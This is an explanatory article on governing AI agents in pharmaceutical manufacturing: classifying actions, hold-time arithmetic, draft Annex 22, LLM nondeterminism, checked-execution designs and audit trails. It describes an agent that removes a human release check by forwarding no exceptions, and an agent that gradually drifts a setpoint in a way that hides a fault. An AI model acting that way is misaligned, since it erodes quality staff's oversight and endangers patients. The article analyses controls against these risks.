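1. Does the action set a registered parameter, meaning one that the marketing authorisation specifies? The European Commission's *Chapter 5* (2014), the production chapter of the EU's GMP guide, requires production to follow the authorisation, so the plant rejects a value outside the registered range and takes one inside it to the next test.
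2. Does the action take the process past a validated limit, such as a hold time or a cleaning interval? If so, it causes a deviation.
3. Does it change the status of a material? The US regulations, in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), require plants to withhold ingredients from use until the quality unit releases them, and to quarantine finished products until release.
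4. Does it change the status of equipment, for instance from "dirty" to "clean" or from "under repair" to "available"?
5. Does it create or change a GMP record? Moving a batch to another press does, because the batch record must identify the major equipment used.

If the answer to one of the last three questions is yes, the direction of the change also matters. Marking a press as dirty only stops people from using it, while marking it as clean lets the next product in.

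The invented plant sorts actions into five classes. Routine actions get a "no" on every test. Actions inside limits affect the product or its records but stay within ranges that people have validated and approved. Protective actions stop or hold something. Deviations are a separate class. Reserved actions release something or change the approved process. An action that fits several classes goes into the strictest one. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would bar language models from critical applications, which it defines by their "direct impact". Most actions outside the routine class could well have such an impact.

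The plant has to apply the tests to the state that results from an action. If an agent raises the dryer temperature by 1 °C six times, each step looks trivial, but the dryer has gone from 60 to 66 °C, which is outside the registered range. A plan with several parts also has to be tested as a whole, because a delay and a change of press may each be acceptable but cause trouble together.

### How a change of sequence affects quality

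In a tablet plant, rescheduling can affect quality in at least seven ways, and Q9(R1) lists production sequences among the subjects for risk management.

Hold time is the most direct of these. WHO's *General guidance on hold‑time studies* (2015) defines it as how long a material can wait under specified conditions and still meet its specifications. Granules can take up moisture or degrade as they wait, so a plant tests samples at intervals and sets a maximum hold time for each stage, from the binder solution to the bulk coated tablets.

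Machines have hold times too. A dirty hold time limits how long a press may stand uncleaned after a batch, since old residue can be harder to remove. A clean hold time limits how long a cleaned press may wait before use. Under Annex 15 of the EU guide, which covers validation, plants should define both limits (quoted by the industry association A3P, 2018). If the failed press in the invented plant contains residue and the repair takes two days, the dirty hold time may run out. The replacement press may have been clean for too long by the time batch A arrives.

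Plants often run several batches of one product in a row, called a campaign, with only light cleaning between batches and a full cleaning at the end. The permitted length of a campaign depends on how well the final cleaning works after that many batches. *Planned Annex 15 Revision*, a commentary on the draft of the present annex, already treated campaign length as a subject for cleaning validation. If the agent adds batch A to the end of a campaign on another press, that campaign may exceed its permitted length.

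Batch A may also follow a different product. Under European Commission guidance, a plant should not process different products in the same room, at the same time or one after the other, unless there is no risk of mix-up or cross-contamination. That risk is assessed partly on the products' toxicity and potency, so their order can matter. Traces of a hormone in a vitamin tablet are likely to be more dangerous than traces of the vitamin in a hormone tablet. A scheduler that stores only whether two products may share a press does not account for their order.

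The new press must also be suitable. Under the same chapter, plants should validate significant process changes, including a change of equipment, if they may affect product quality. The validation study may already include a second press of the same model, but it probably doesn't include an older one with a different feeder, even if the MES lists that press as free and in working order.

Materials and staff training also limit how orders can be rescheduled. In the EU, plants should use only starting materials that are within their retest period, so the active ingredient for a postponed order may need retesting. Under the eCFR text, plants must normally use the oldest approved stock first, and staff need training in the operations they perform. Moving an order to the night shift can therefore fail because nobody on that shift has trained on the press. Delay also uses up shelf life, which WHO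 counts from when the active ingredient is mixed with other ingredients, regardless of any hold time. A 14-hour delay makes little difference to a tablet with a two-year shelf life, but repeated delays of several weeks would.

Swapping two batches of the same product on the same press can break a record-keeping rule, even though the tablets are just as good. Section 211.182 normally requires US plants to keep a separate log for each major piece of equipment. It waives the log for equipment dedicated to one product, but only if the plant makes the batches in numerical sequence. If a plant relies on this waiver and the agent runs batch 118 before batch 117, the plant no longer meets the condition.

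### The arithmetic for batch A

In the invented plant, the validated hold time for this product's granules is 72 hours. Batch A was due to start at 02:10, when its granules had waited 61 hours, so 11 hours remain. The check is a sum:

time already waited + delay ≤ validated hold time

The agent's proposed delay of 14 hours would bring the granules' waiting time to 61 + 14 = 75 hours, three hours over the limit, so the move would cause a deviation. A delay of 8 hours would bring the total to 69 hours, and the move would be allowed provided the press, its cleaning status and the staff pass their own checks.

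The 14-hour plan may be legal. The eCFR text allows a plant to exceed a time limit if doing so does not compromise quality and the plant justifies and documents it. In the EU, plants should avoid deviations as far as possible, and a competent person should approve any deviation in writing. The plan would be hard to defend if an 8-hour slot were available.

The limit also doesn't prove that granules are bad after 75 hours. WHO notes that a study need not continue until the material fails, so a limit of 72 hours may only mean that the plant stopped testing there. WHO's example for granules uses samples taken after 15, 30 and 45 days, so 72 hours looks short. The product may be unusually sensitive to moisture, or the original study may have been limited. If the study was limited, a longer one could raise the limit for future batches, but at 02:10 the agent still has no test data for 75 hours.

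The sum also depends on when the clock stops, which at the invented plant is when compression starts. If the validation study had required all the granules to be compressed within 72 hours, and compression took five hours, the 8-hour plan would end at 74 hours and fail too. *Dirty and Clean Hold Times*, from the validation software vendor ValGenesis, raises the same problem for cleaned equipment, where the hold could end at first contact with the product or after a required step before use. The agent has to use the study's definition, which may be in a document outside the MES.

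The agent may have to delay another batch to create an 8-hour slot. Suppose batch D has waited 50 hours and would now start six hours later. Its total wait would be 56 hours, which is fine if D has the same limit, but the agent has to run the check for D and every other batch it displaces.

ValGenesis also advises against making the validated maximum a routine production target. That is good advice for granules too, because a program that minimises idle time will tend to use every hour it is allowed. The invented plant could set a warning at 66 hours, so that the 8-hour plan would pass but a person would be notified. Under this plan the press starts at 10:10 and compression must begin by 13:10 to stay within the limit, which leaves that person a margin of three hours.

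### Adjustments, corrections and changes to the process

People on a shop floor may describe all kinds of interventions as "correcting the process", but the quality system distinguishes four of them.

A process adjustment keeps a normal process on target. Raising the dryer temperature from 60 to 63 °C is an adjustment because the plant has validated the range from 55 to 65 °C and nothing has gone wrong. The range for one setting usually applies only when the others are near their normal values. Nobody may have tested 63 °C with low airflow and a high feed rate, so the agent's limits should cover combinations of settings.

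An immediate correction deals with a problem that has already occurred. If some granules leave the dryer too wet, diverting them into a separate container is a correction. This protects the batch but does not fix the cause, and the plant still has to record the deviation.

A corrective action removes the cause of a problem so that the problem doesn't recur. If a clogged air filter made the granules wet, replacing the filter is a repair, while changing the maintenance schedule so that staff replace it earlier is a corrective action. A preventive action removes the cause of a problem that has not yet happened, for example by making the same schedule change for a second dryer that has worked well so far.

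Only corrective and preventive actions may change a validated process, and the plant must take any such change through change control, the procedure for assessing and approving changes to validated systems. US law requires the quality unit to approve changes to written production procedures, and under European Commission guidance, significant changes should be validated. If the new value is outside the marketing authorisation, the plant must also involve the regulator. An agent can draft the proposal and collect the data for it, but access rights alone don't authorise it to make the change.

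An agent can easily cross the boundary between an adjustment and a change without anyone noticing. Suppose it raises the dryer temperature by half a degree every week as the filter clogs. Each adjustment is inside the range, the granules stay dry, and no deviation appears. After two months the dryer is at 64 °C and the plant has missed the filter problem. An operator making the same adjustments by hand might have complained. Without that complaint, the plant can rely on a rule that a run of adjustments in the same direction triggers an investigation. If the agent learns from these weeks and makes 64 °C its new starting point, it has changed the process.

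### Why holding and releasing a batch carry unequal risks

Putting batch C on hold and lifting the hold both change a material's status. An MES may control both with the same permission, but they belong in different classes.

If the agent holds a good batch by mistake, staff lose time but can lift the hold in the morning. If it releases a bad one, the tablets may reach patients before anyone notices, and a recall can't undo the doses people have taken. GMP law already reflects this difference. Under the eCFR text, finished batches are quarantined by default, so a hold leaves a batch in quarantine until it is released.

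Comparing the expected costs of holding a batch and letting it continue can help a plant set a trigger for holds. Suppose that holding a good batch costs 1 unit and letting a bad one continue costs 200 (invented figures). If *p* is the probability that the batch is bad, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1 for holding and *p* × 200 for continuing. Holding is cheaper whenever *p* exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%, so an agent that is 99% sure that batch C is fine should still hold it. At 99.6%, continuing would be cheaper, but the agent still couldn't release the batch, because the law gives that decision to the quality unit regardless of anyone's estimate.

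Holds can do harm too. EMA's definition of harm includes damage to health from the loss of a product's availability, and an agent that holds too many batches of a scarce medicine could contribute to a shortage. Unfinished material also keeps aging while on hold. If the agent put batch A on hold at 02:10 and nobody looked at it until the next night, the granules would pass their 72-hour limit. Stopping the dryer mid-run could spoil the granules inside it. The invented plant therefore lets the agent place a hold only if it alerts a person and states when the material's hold time runs out.

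Some agents can in effect release a batch without changing its status. Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, a column by the consultant Kayla Britt, describes an agent that reviews batch records and sends only the exceptions to quality staff. The agent compares a result with a limit that is current and approved but belongs to a different strength of the product. The result passes, staff never see the exception, and they approve the record. By forwarding nothing, the agent removes a check that the release relies on, so the plant should classify it as affecting release. A plant that sorted actions by write access would wrongly class this agent as harmless, because it only reads and forwards information.

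### The sorted actions

All the actions in the table belong to the invented plant. The first three are the agent's proposals from 02:10.

| Action | What decides the class | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Move batch A, 14 hours late | 75 hours against a hold time of 72 | Deviation |
| Raise the dryer from 60 to 63 °C | Inside the registered and validated range, with other settings normal | Inside limits |
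| Put batch C on hold | Stops further processing; a person can undo it | Protective |
| Move batch A, 8 hours late | 69 hours; press, cleaning and staff also pass | Inside limits |
| Lift the hold on batch C after a second sample passes | Lets suspect tablets continue; the first failure still needs an investigation | Reserved |
| Raise the dryer to 66 °C | Outside the marketing authorisation | Reserved, and not allowed under the present authorisation |
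| Make 63 °C the normal starting temperature | Changes the approved process, although 63 °C is inside the range | Reserved |
| Run batch 118 before batch 117 on a dedicated press | Breaks the numerical sequence | Inside limits if the plant keeps an equipment log; otherwise a deviation |
| Add one more batch before a full clean | Depends on the validated campaign length | Inside limits up to the maximum; a deviation beyond it |
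| Hold every batch pressed that day after one failed sample | Protects patients but may delay a scarce medicine | Protective, with an urgent alert |
| Forward no exceptions from a batch record | Removes a human check before release | Reserved |
| Postpone an order before anyone has weighed its materials | No granules are waiting; retest dates still allow the new date | Routine |

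## Choosing the kind of system that may take the action

Raising the hypothetical plant's dryer from 60 to 63 °C stays within limits, so people could approve it in advance and let a machine carry it out. Conventional automation already works this way. The current dispute is about which kinds of AI may do the same. Under the EU's draft Annex 22, that would depend mainly on whether a model always gives the same output for the same input.

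### Machines that already act without a signature

The simplest case is an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks or stops an action. For example, an interlock can keep a press from starting while its guard is open. Nobody signs off each time it does this, because engineers tested the rule before the press went into use.

Feedback control also changes the process. In the invented plant, granules should leave the dryer with 2.0% moisture, and the upper limit is 2.5%. At 02:10 the sensor trend points to 2.6% by about 02:20. If trials have shown that each extra degree of inlet air lowers the moisture by 0.2 percentage points, the correction is

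(2.6 − 2.0) / 0.2 = 3 °C

This one-line formula gives the same 63 °C that the agent proposed.

Model predictive control is useful when several settings interact. The controller contains a mathematical model of the dryer. Every minute or so, it predicts the moisture over the next 20 minutes for many possible sequences of settings and discards any sequence that breaks a limit. It then picks the one with the lowest score, for example

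sum of (predicted moisture − target)² + *w* × (change in temperature)²

where *w* determines how strongly the controller avoids abrupt changes. The controller carries out only the first step of the sequence, then takes new readings and repeats the calculation.

Continuous production lines can also reject material automatically. Some granules move through the equipment faster than others, so the line has to divert more material than the sensor flagged. Suppose a line carries 0.5 kg a minute, the sensor detects excess moisture for 6 minutes, and granules take 2 to 8 minutes to travel from the sensor to a diversion gate. The first wet granules can reach the gate 2 minutes after the sensor first detects the problem, and the last can arrive at 6 + 8 = 14 minutes, so the gate has to divert everything for 12 minutes. It diverts 6 kg, of which about 3 kg is too wet. Engineers measure the travel times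 beforehand and build them into the gate's logic.

Real-time release testing replaces some laboratory tests on finished tablets with data from the production line, such as an optical measurement of the active ingredient. The quality unit or the QP still decides whether to release the batch, so only the collection of evidence is automatic.

US law permits all of this in general terms. Section 211.68 lets a plant use automatic equipment, including computers, that performs its function satisfactorily, as long as the plant calibrates, inspects or checks it under a written programme. For some steps that normally need two people, such as weighing out ingredients, the equipment can replace one of them if a person checks that it worked properly.

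ICH Q8, the guideline on pharmaceutical development, adds the concept of a design space, a combination of material properties and process settings that the company has shown to give a good product. The regulator assesses the design space as part of the marketing authorisation. Moving within it does not count as a change, but leaving it normally requires a regulatory procedure. Under ICH Q13, the 2022 guideline on continuous manufacturing, companies are expected to define and justify in advance when the line will divert (reject) material and how much.

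Regulators have approved commercial products on this basis. In July 2015, FDA approved Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis tablet that Vertex makes on a continuous line. In April 2016, it allowed Janssen to switch its existing HIV medicine Prezista from batch to continuous production. Continuous lines depend on automatic monitoring because the material keeps moving while a person decides what to do.

In all these cases, people approved both the limits and the logic before the machine acted. An engineer can work out beforehand what the dryer's controller will do at any moisture reading. Nobody can predict what a language model will do with every input, so a plant can approve the model's limits in advance but not its logic.

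The boundary between conventional automation and AI isn't sharp. A predictive controller's coefficients, for example, may come from a statistical fit to plant data, which is a modest form of training. EMA's *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting* (2024) records that the agency discussed process models, digital twins and AI together at a meeting with industry in October 2023. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* notes that the risk of a digital twin depends on whether it is part of the control system or only helps plan production runs.

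### What draft Annex 22 covers and excludes

The PIC/S draft applies to models that acquired their function through training. An ordinary feedback loop is explicitly programmed, so it falls outside the draft and stays under Annex 11. The draft allows a trained model in a critical application if it is static and deterministic. Static means all its parameters are fixed and it doesn't learn from new data during use. Deterministic means identical inputs give identical outputs.

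Under the draft, models that keep learning and models with probabilistic output "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft then applies this rule to generative AI and large language models, excluding them from critical applications by name.

The annex would allow a frozen network that predicts moisture from dryer readings, or one that sorts camera images of tablets into good and defective, if the network passed the annex's tests. The moisture model could also supply the number that a controller writes to the dryer, because the draft covers both models that automate a task and models that assist a person.

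Agents are harder to classify because the word "agent" does not appear in the six-page draft, as Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. A plant therefore has to classify an agent by its properties. An agent that runs on a language model is generative, and one that can take different steps on two runs of the same task is probabilistic.

An agent with a frozen model can still keep notes on past shifts and read them before every decision. It might choose 63 °C this week and 61 °C next week from the same readings because its notes have changed. The draft's glossary defines "static" by fixed parameters, so this agent might qualify as static. But the scope section says adaptive models adapt "by incorporating new data", which suggests that it wouldn't. A plant can avoid the question by freezing the notes along with the model.

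### The reasoning behind the exclusion

The draft sets out the exclusion without arguing for it. The likely argument runs as follows:

1. Before a plant uses a system in a critical application, it needs evidence that the system will perform as intended.
2. The evidence comes from tests on a limited number of cases, and it remains valid only while the system in use behaves like the system that people tested.
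3. A model that keeps learning, or that can answer the same question differently, may not behave like the tested system.
4. Language models can answer the same question differently.
5. Tests therefore can't justify their use in critical applications.

Few people in the industry dispute the need for evidence. Drapeau calls the validated state "a claim about continuity", which sums up why tests done in March should still count in October. Continuous learning breaks that continuity, because after six months the plant has a model that nobody tested.

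Variable output is a less clear-cut case, because it requires more test runs. If a model answers a particular question wrongly on 1% of its runs, a single test has a 99% chance of missing the problem. The plant would need 299 correct runs in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate for that one question is below 1%, since 0.99^299 is about 5%. With a deterministic model, one run per question is enough. But needing more runs does not make testing impossible, so the conclusion is stronger than the premises support.

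### Why a language model can vary at temperature zero

The premise that language models answer the same question differently also needs checking, because it depends on how people run them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that test suites rely on the output being repeatable at this setting, but that in practice it is not.

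The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs a vast number of such additions for every token.

Rounding would not make results vary between runs if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order is often the same for inputs of the same shape. But servers combine requests from many users into batches to save time, and the size of the batch can change how the graphics processor divides up the sums. The plant's question about the dryer might share a batch with three other requests at 02:10 and with forty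 at 02:11.

The resulting differences are tiny, but they spread through the layers of the model and from one token to the next, according to *LLM-42* (2026). When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampling.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) measured the effect by asking a model with 235 billion parameters to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so that difference was harmless, but the same mechanism could just as well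 change a process temperature.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that batch size, the number and type of graphics processors, and numerical precision all change the answers and accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero. In one of their examples, accuracy varied by up to 9%. A plant might therefore get different decisions from the same model after moving it to a new server.

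The problem is worse for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent acts on its intermediate answers. If one token determines whether the agent checks the moisture sensor or the maintenance log first, that token also determines what information the agent has at the next step.

### What repeatable output costs

Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these routines, compared with 26 seconds normally. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines.

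Other methods also aim to make a model's output more repeatable. *LLM-42* generates tokens the fast way, checks them using a fixed order of operations and redoes any that differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites work in which higher-precision arithmetic made results more stable, though it also takes more computing power. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* studies whether further training can widen the gap between the two top-ranked tokens, so that rounding errors less often change which one ranks first.

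Slower answers would hardly matter for a dryer, so a plant whose agent makes a few decisions an hour could run the model on its own server and process one request at a time. The plant has much less control if it rents the model from a provider that chooses the hardware and the batches.

The premise is therefore true of most language models as companies run them today, but it is not inherent to the technology. Draft Annex 22 would still exclude a language model with fully repeatable output, because it excludes language models by name as well as models whose output is not repeatable. That would be hard to justify if repeatability were the only concern.

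A very strict reading of the draft would also cause trouble for models the draft is meant to allow. A network that inspects tablets also adds rounded numbers, so a tablet whose score is at the threshold could pass at one batch size and fail at another. The plant would have to fix the batch size for that network too, or the final annex would have to require identical decisions instead of identical numbers.

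*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether and treats variability as essential to these models. That goes too far for a dryer, where varying the chosen temperature has no benefit. But fixed output does make testing harder, because testers see only one of several answers that the model scored almost equally, and a slightly different wording of the alarm could produce another.

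### Objections to relying on determinism

Requiring deterministic output does not prevent a model from making the same mistake every time. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that classified deviations by risk. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the client also used it at a packaging site. When it didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low or medium, although some should have been high. Each rating looked reasonable to the people who approved it, and reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site.

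A plant can reduce random errors, but not those of a deterministic model, by running the model several times and taking the majority answer. If a model errs on 1% of its runs, independently each time, taking the majority of three runs lowers the error rate to about 0.03%. The improvement is usually smaller for language models because their errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a situation once tends to misread it on most runs.

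Another objection is that people aren't deterministic either. Drapeau points out that GMP handles human variability with procedures, training, monitoring and a named person accountable for the decision. Drug makers also validate laboratory tests that use living cells, even though the results of those tests naturally vary. IFPMA wants regulators to apply the same standard to AI and people, which would require companies to measure how well their people perform.

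The comparison with people has limits. Drapeau himself considers variable output only part of the problem with language models. The user often can't inspect the training data, a high probability for a token doesn't mean the statement is true, and the supplier may change the model without the plant knowing. A model used on twelve lines also has the same weaknesses on all of them, whereas twelve operators would each have different ones.

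The most practically important objection is that a plant can put controls around a model. ISPE therefore argues that companies should be free to use dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if they have rigorously evaluated and justified them. This works only if the controls can detect wrong answers. A simple rule can reject a dryer temperature of 73 °C but can't detect that a plausible explanation for a deviation is wrong.

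Determinism is thus a rather poor substitute for the properties that matter, but an inspector can check it by running the same input twice. A requirement for "adequate guardrails" would be much more open to dispute.

### What industry asked for and how EMA responded

EFPIA, the European trade federation for the research-based drug industry, published *Application of AI in a GMP manufacturing environment* (2024) before the draft appeared. The paper argues that existing GMP frameworks already provide a process for assessing and reducing risks, and that companies can apply that process to the new risks of AI.

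IFPMA finds the draft too prescriptive and restrictive. It describes the EU annexes as regulation and "not just guidance", which overstates their legal status but not their practical weight. IFPMA acknowledges that most current applications use locked algorithms. For models that learn, it suggests agreeing performance criteria with the regulator in advance, so that an updated algorithm could go into use once it meets them. This would extend pre-approval from the machine's actions to changes in its algorithm.

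When industry associations, including EFPIA, raised generative AI at a meeting in February 2026, regulators said they had no position yet and were in "listening mode" (EMA, 2026). By May, EMA was considering a different approach. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' working group, said in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafting group would have to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. If it did, the text would focus on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a company can reduce the risks.

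EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry representatives as leaders of all six topics on the open first day of the workshop at the end of June. EFPIA had regulatory pathways, the limits of risk-based control, and human oversight. ISPE had validation, and PDA, an association of drug manufacturing professionals, had technical reliability and cybersecurity. The annex's drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day.

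According to its event page, EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain incorrect recommendations and fabricated data, and what should happen when they fail. It asked how guardrails can stay effective when a supplier updates the underlying model. It also asked whether the effort could become so disproportionate in some critical functions that companies should not use generative AI there at all.

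EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, and in August Drapeau still described that report as expected. He infers from the workshop that regulators are willing to reconsider, but says this is his own interpretation. The questions would be just as consistent with a limited change, such as allowing language models where a fixed check can catch their errors, as with a broader one.

FDA's warning letter to Purolea required an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, later said that the review must happen before anyone acts on the output. Since the letter concerned documents, FDA may not have had dryer controls in mind. Read literally, though, the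 statement also covers deterministic agents, so it would prevent some automatic actions that draft Annex 22 would permit.

### Three ways to connect the model to the dryer

A plant can have the model advise a person, have fixed rules check and execute the model's proposals, or let the model act directly. All the figures below are for the invented plant.

With an advisory model, the agent displays its recommendation of 63 °C at 02:10, and the operator decides whether to enter it. The dryer takes five minutes to respond, so the operator has until 02:15 to prevent wet granules. If the operator is busy with the failed press and enters it only at 02:30, the moisture is too high from 02:20 to 02:35. The gate diverts granules for those 15 minutes plus 6 more to cover the spread in travel times, and the plant loses 10.5 kg over the 21 minutes. The delay does not endanger patients, because the gate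 works independently of the model.

With checked execution, the agent has no write access to the dryer. It sends its proposal to a separate program that engineers wrote and the quality unit approved. The program applies these rules:

- The new set point must be between 57 and 64 °C, a narrower range than the approved one.
- The set point may change by at most 3 °C in 30 minutes.
- The airflow and feed rate must be within the region that people validated for the new temperature.
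- Two moisture sensors must agree, and both readings must be less than a minute old.
- After two changes in the same direction, a person must look for the cause before a third.

If the proposal fails any check, the dryer stays at 60 °C and the operator gets an alarm. If it passes them all, the program raises the setpoint to 63 °C. If the moisture hasn't fallen after 15 minutes, the program returns the dryer to 60 °C and calls the operator.

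These rules stop a proposal of 73 °C, but not every mistake. The agent could still mask a clogged filter for a while. The tablets should still be good, because people validated every combination that the rules allow. The rules only have to ensure that every permitted action is acceptable, whether or not the model is right.

Because of that condition, checked execution is useful for temperatures, speeds and start times, where people can validate a whole range, but not for releasing a batch, where the only options are yes and no and one of them may harm patients.

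With direct action, the agent has its own login to the control system and can write any value that the system accepts. An interlock that protects the equipment might block 150 °C and allow 73 °C, which is safe for the dryer but outside the marketing authorisation. The advantage of direct action is that the agent can respond to situations for which nobody has written a rule. For a regulated plant, this is also the main drawback, because nobody has validated a response to those situations. Direct action isn't meaningfully faster, since the checks in the separate program take a fraction of a second.

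| Design | If the model proposes 73 °C | Language model under draft Annex 22 | FDA's 2026 statement, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The operator has to notice the error | Doubtful | Someone from the quality unit must clear the advice |
| Checked execution | The program rejects it | Not allowed as drafted | No exception for rules that people approved in advance |
| Direct action | The dryer may go to 73 °C | Not allowed | Not allowed |

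It is doubtful whether the draft permits even advice from a language model. The draft provides for human checking of a language model's output only in noncritical work, and setting the temperature of a dryer that is processing a medicine is hardly noncritical. A plant could still argue that the advice has no direct impact on quality because the operator makes the decision. The case for excluding checked execution is clearer, because the model's number goes to the dryer whenever it passes the rules.

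The invented plant can avoid much of this difficulty by dividing up the agent's work. A static, deterministic moisture model calculates the set point, and the fixed rules check and execute it. The language model only reads the maintenance records and suggests that staff inspect the filter. This arrangement fits the EU draft if the moisture model passes its tests. For US-bound batches, the plant would have to argue that its quality unit cleared the output by approving the rules, and FDA has not said whether it accepts that argument. If FDA doesn't, a conventional controller with the one-line formula can make the same correction.

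## What the audit trail must record when an agent acts

When a proposal passes the invented plant's fixed rules, a value in the MES or the dryer controls changes without anyone entering it. Years later, an inspector may want to know who changed it and why. Three texts set out what the plant's audit trail must contain, but only one clearly covers a change that software makes on its own.

### The requirements clause by clause

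In the US, paragraph (e) of eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trail that independently records when "operator entries and actions" created, changed or deleted an electronic record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record, and FDA must be able to review and copy it. The paragraph doesn't require a reason for the change. It doesn't explicitly require a name either, but other paragraphs allow only authorised individuals to alter a record, and a company could hardly prove it had complied without names.

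In the EU, the guidance in force is clause 9 of the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011). It is softer than the US text because it only advises manufacturers to consider, based on a risk assessment, building in "a record of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions". They should also document the reason for each change or deletion, keep the trail in a form people can understand, and review it regularly. The clause covers later changes to a value but not its first entry. National law can be stricter. *Audit Trail-Deviations in the course of Inspections* quotes a German regulation that forbids changes that leave it unclear whether they were made at the time of the original entry or later.

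PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the draft of July 2025, has ten clauses on audit trails. For every change, the trail should capture:

- who made it, including the user's role if the user may have more than one
- what changed, with the old and the new value
- when it happened, with the time zone if applicable
- why, which the system should prompt the user to state whenever a value changes

The system should record each event as it happens, not at the end of a process. The trail should be switched on and locked at all times, and no user should be able to edit it. Only a system administrator who takes no part in GMP work should be able to change its settings, change the system time or deactivate it, and each of these actions should create an entry. Users should be able to search and sort the data. Inspectors should be able to do the same with the electronic copy they receive, so a locked PDF of the agent's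 log would not be enough.

EMA's work plan targeted the fourth quarter of 2026 for the final text, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA: New Plans for the EU GMP Guide*. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the text as a work in progress.

### Changes that no user makes

The draft requires systems to log "all manual user interactions". This means the system has to log a planner moving batch A by hand but, on a literal reading, not the agent making the same move through a software interface.

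Part 11 has a similar problem. "Operator entries and actions" most naturally means entries and actions by an operator. Ofni Systems' *21 CFR 11.10(e)*, a software vendor's guide, explains it that way, as covering data that users enter, edit or delete. Grammatically, the phrase could also mean operator entries plus any actions that modify a record, including an agent's, but that reading is strained. The 2011 annex is the broadest of the three because it covers all GMP-relevant changes, whatever their origin.

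The draft would therefore be narrower on this point than the text it replaces, probably by accident. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025) summarises the new requirement as mandatory audit trails for systems that control processes or manage data, without the word "manual". The European Commission also describes the revision as strengthening the controls on audit trails, which would be odd if it exempted changes that software makes.

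There are good reasons to log the agent's changes whatever the word "manual" means. The draft defines an audit trail as something that lets people reconstruct what happened to a record. If batch A's start time changes from 02:10 to 10:10 with no entry, nobody can do that. The draft also applies ALCOA+ to all data in GMP systems, and an unexplained change is neither attributable nor complete. The strongest reason is clause 2.8, under which data integrity should not decrease when a computerised system replaces a manual operation. When planners rescheduled by hand, the trail contained a name, the old and new start times and a reason for every move. If the agent takes over and its moves are not logged, the plant loses that information.

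FDA has normally not enforced Part 11's own audit trail requirement since 2003, so a US plant faces more enforcement risk from Part 211's rules on production and batch records. Section 211.100 requires plants to document production steps as they perform them. Section 211.188 requires the batch record to identify the people who perform and check each significant step. If automated equipment performs the step, the record must still identify the person who checked it.

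EU rules impose similar duties. The European Commission's *Regulation 2025/2091* (2025) binds only makers of veterinary medicines but closely follows the guide for human medicines. It requires records to be made "at the time each action is taken", so that all significant manufacturing activities are traceable. For medicines used in clinical trials, Regulation 2017/1569 defines audit trails as "records of all relevant changes and deletions" in stored data, again without limiting them to changes made by people.

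Some engineers will reasonably argue that the word "manual" is deliberate. A controller that adjusts the dryer once a second makes 86,400 adjustments a day. Plants keep these in the historian, because people validated the controller's logic and the historian shows what it did. An audit trail is largely meant to reveal what people did to data, such as repeating a test until it passed, and 50 human entries would be very hard to find among 86,400 automatic ones. If a plant continuously monitors and controls a validated process, the veterinary regulation even lets it limit the batch record to automatic compliance summaries and exception reports. On this view, an agent that stays within pre-approved limits is just more automation and needs no audit trail of its own.

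That argument works for the controller because anyone with its formula and the moisture readings can calculate every adjustment. An agent might choose differently given the same readings, so the plant has to record each decision. If the invented plant's agent takes 80 actions a day, far fewer than the controller's adjustments, the plant can log them all. It can leave the controller's adjustments in the historian and put the agent's actions in a separate, linked log, where they won't bury the human entries. The draft accepts alternative practices that provide at least the same level of control.

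The industry has faced similar questions about what to record. *Events in an Audit Trail and Determination of GMP-Relevant Data* lists one of them, whether an audit trail should contain only operators' entries or also technical malfunctions of important components. The duty to record an agent's action is strong when the action affects a batch or its record, and weak otherwise. For example, no GMP text clearly requires an entry when the agent postpones an order before anyone has weighed the materials. The invented plant logs these actions too, because the agent might have misclassified one that does affect a batch or its record.

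### Naming the agent and the people responsible

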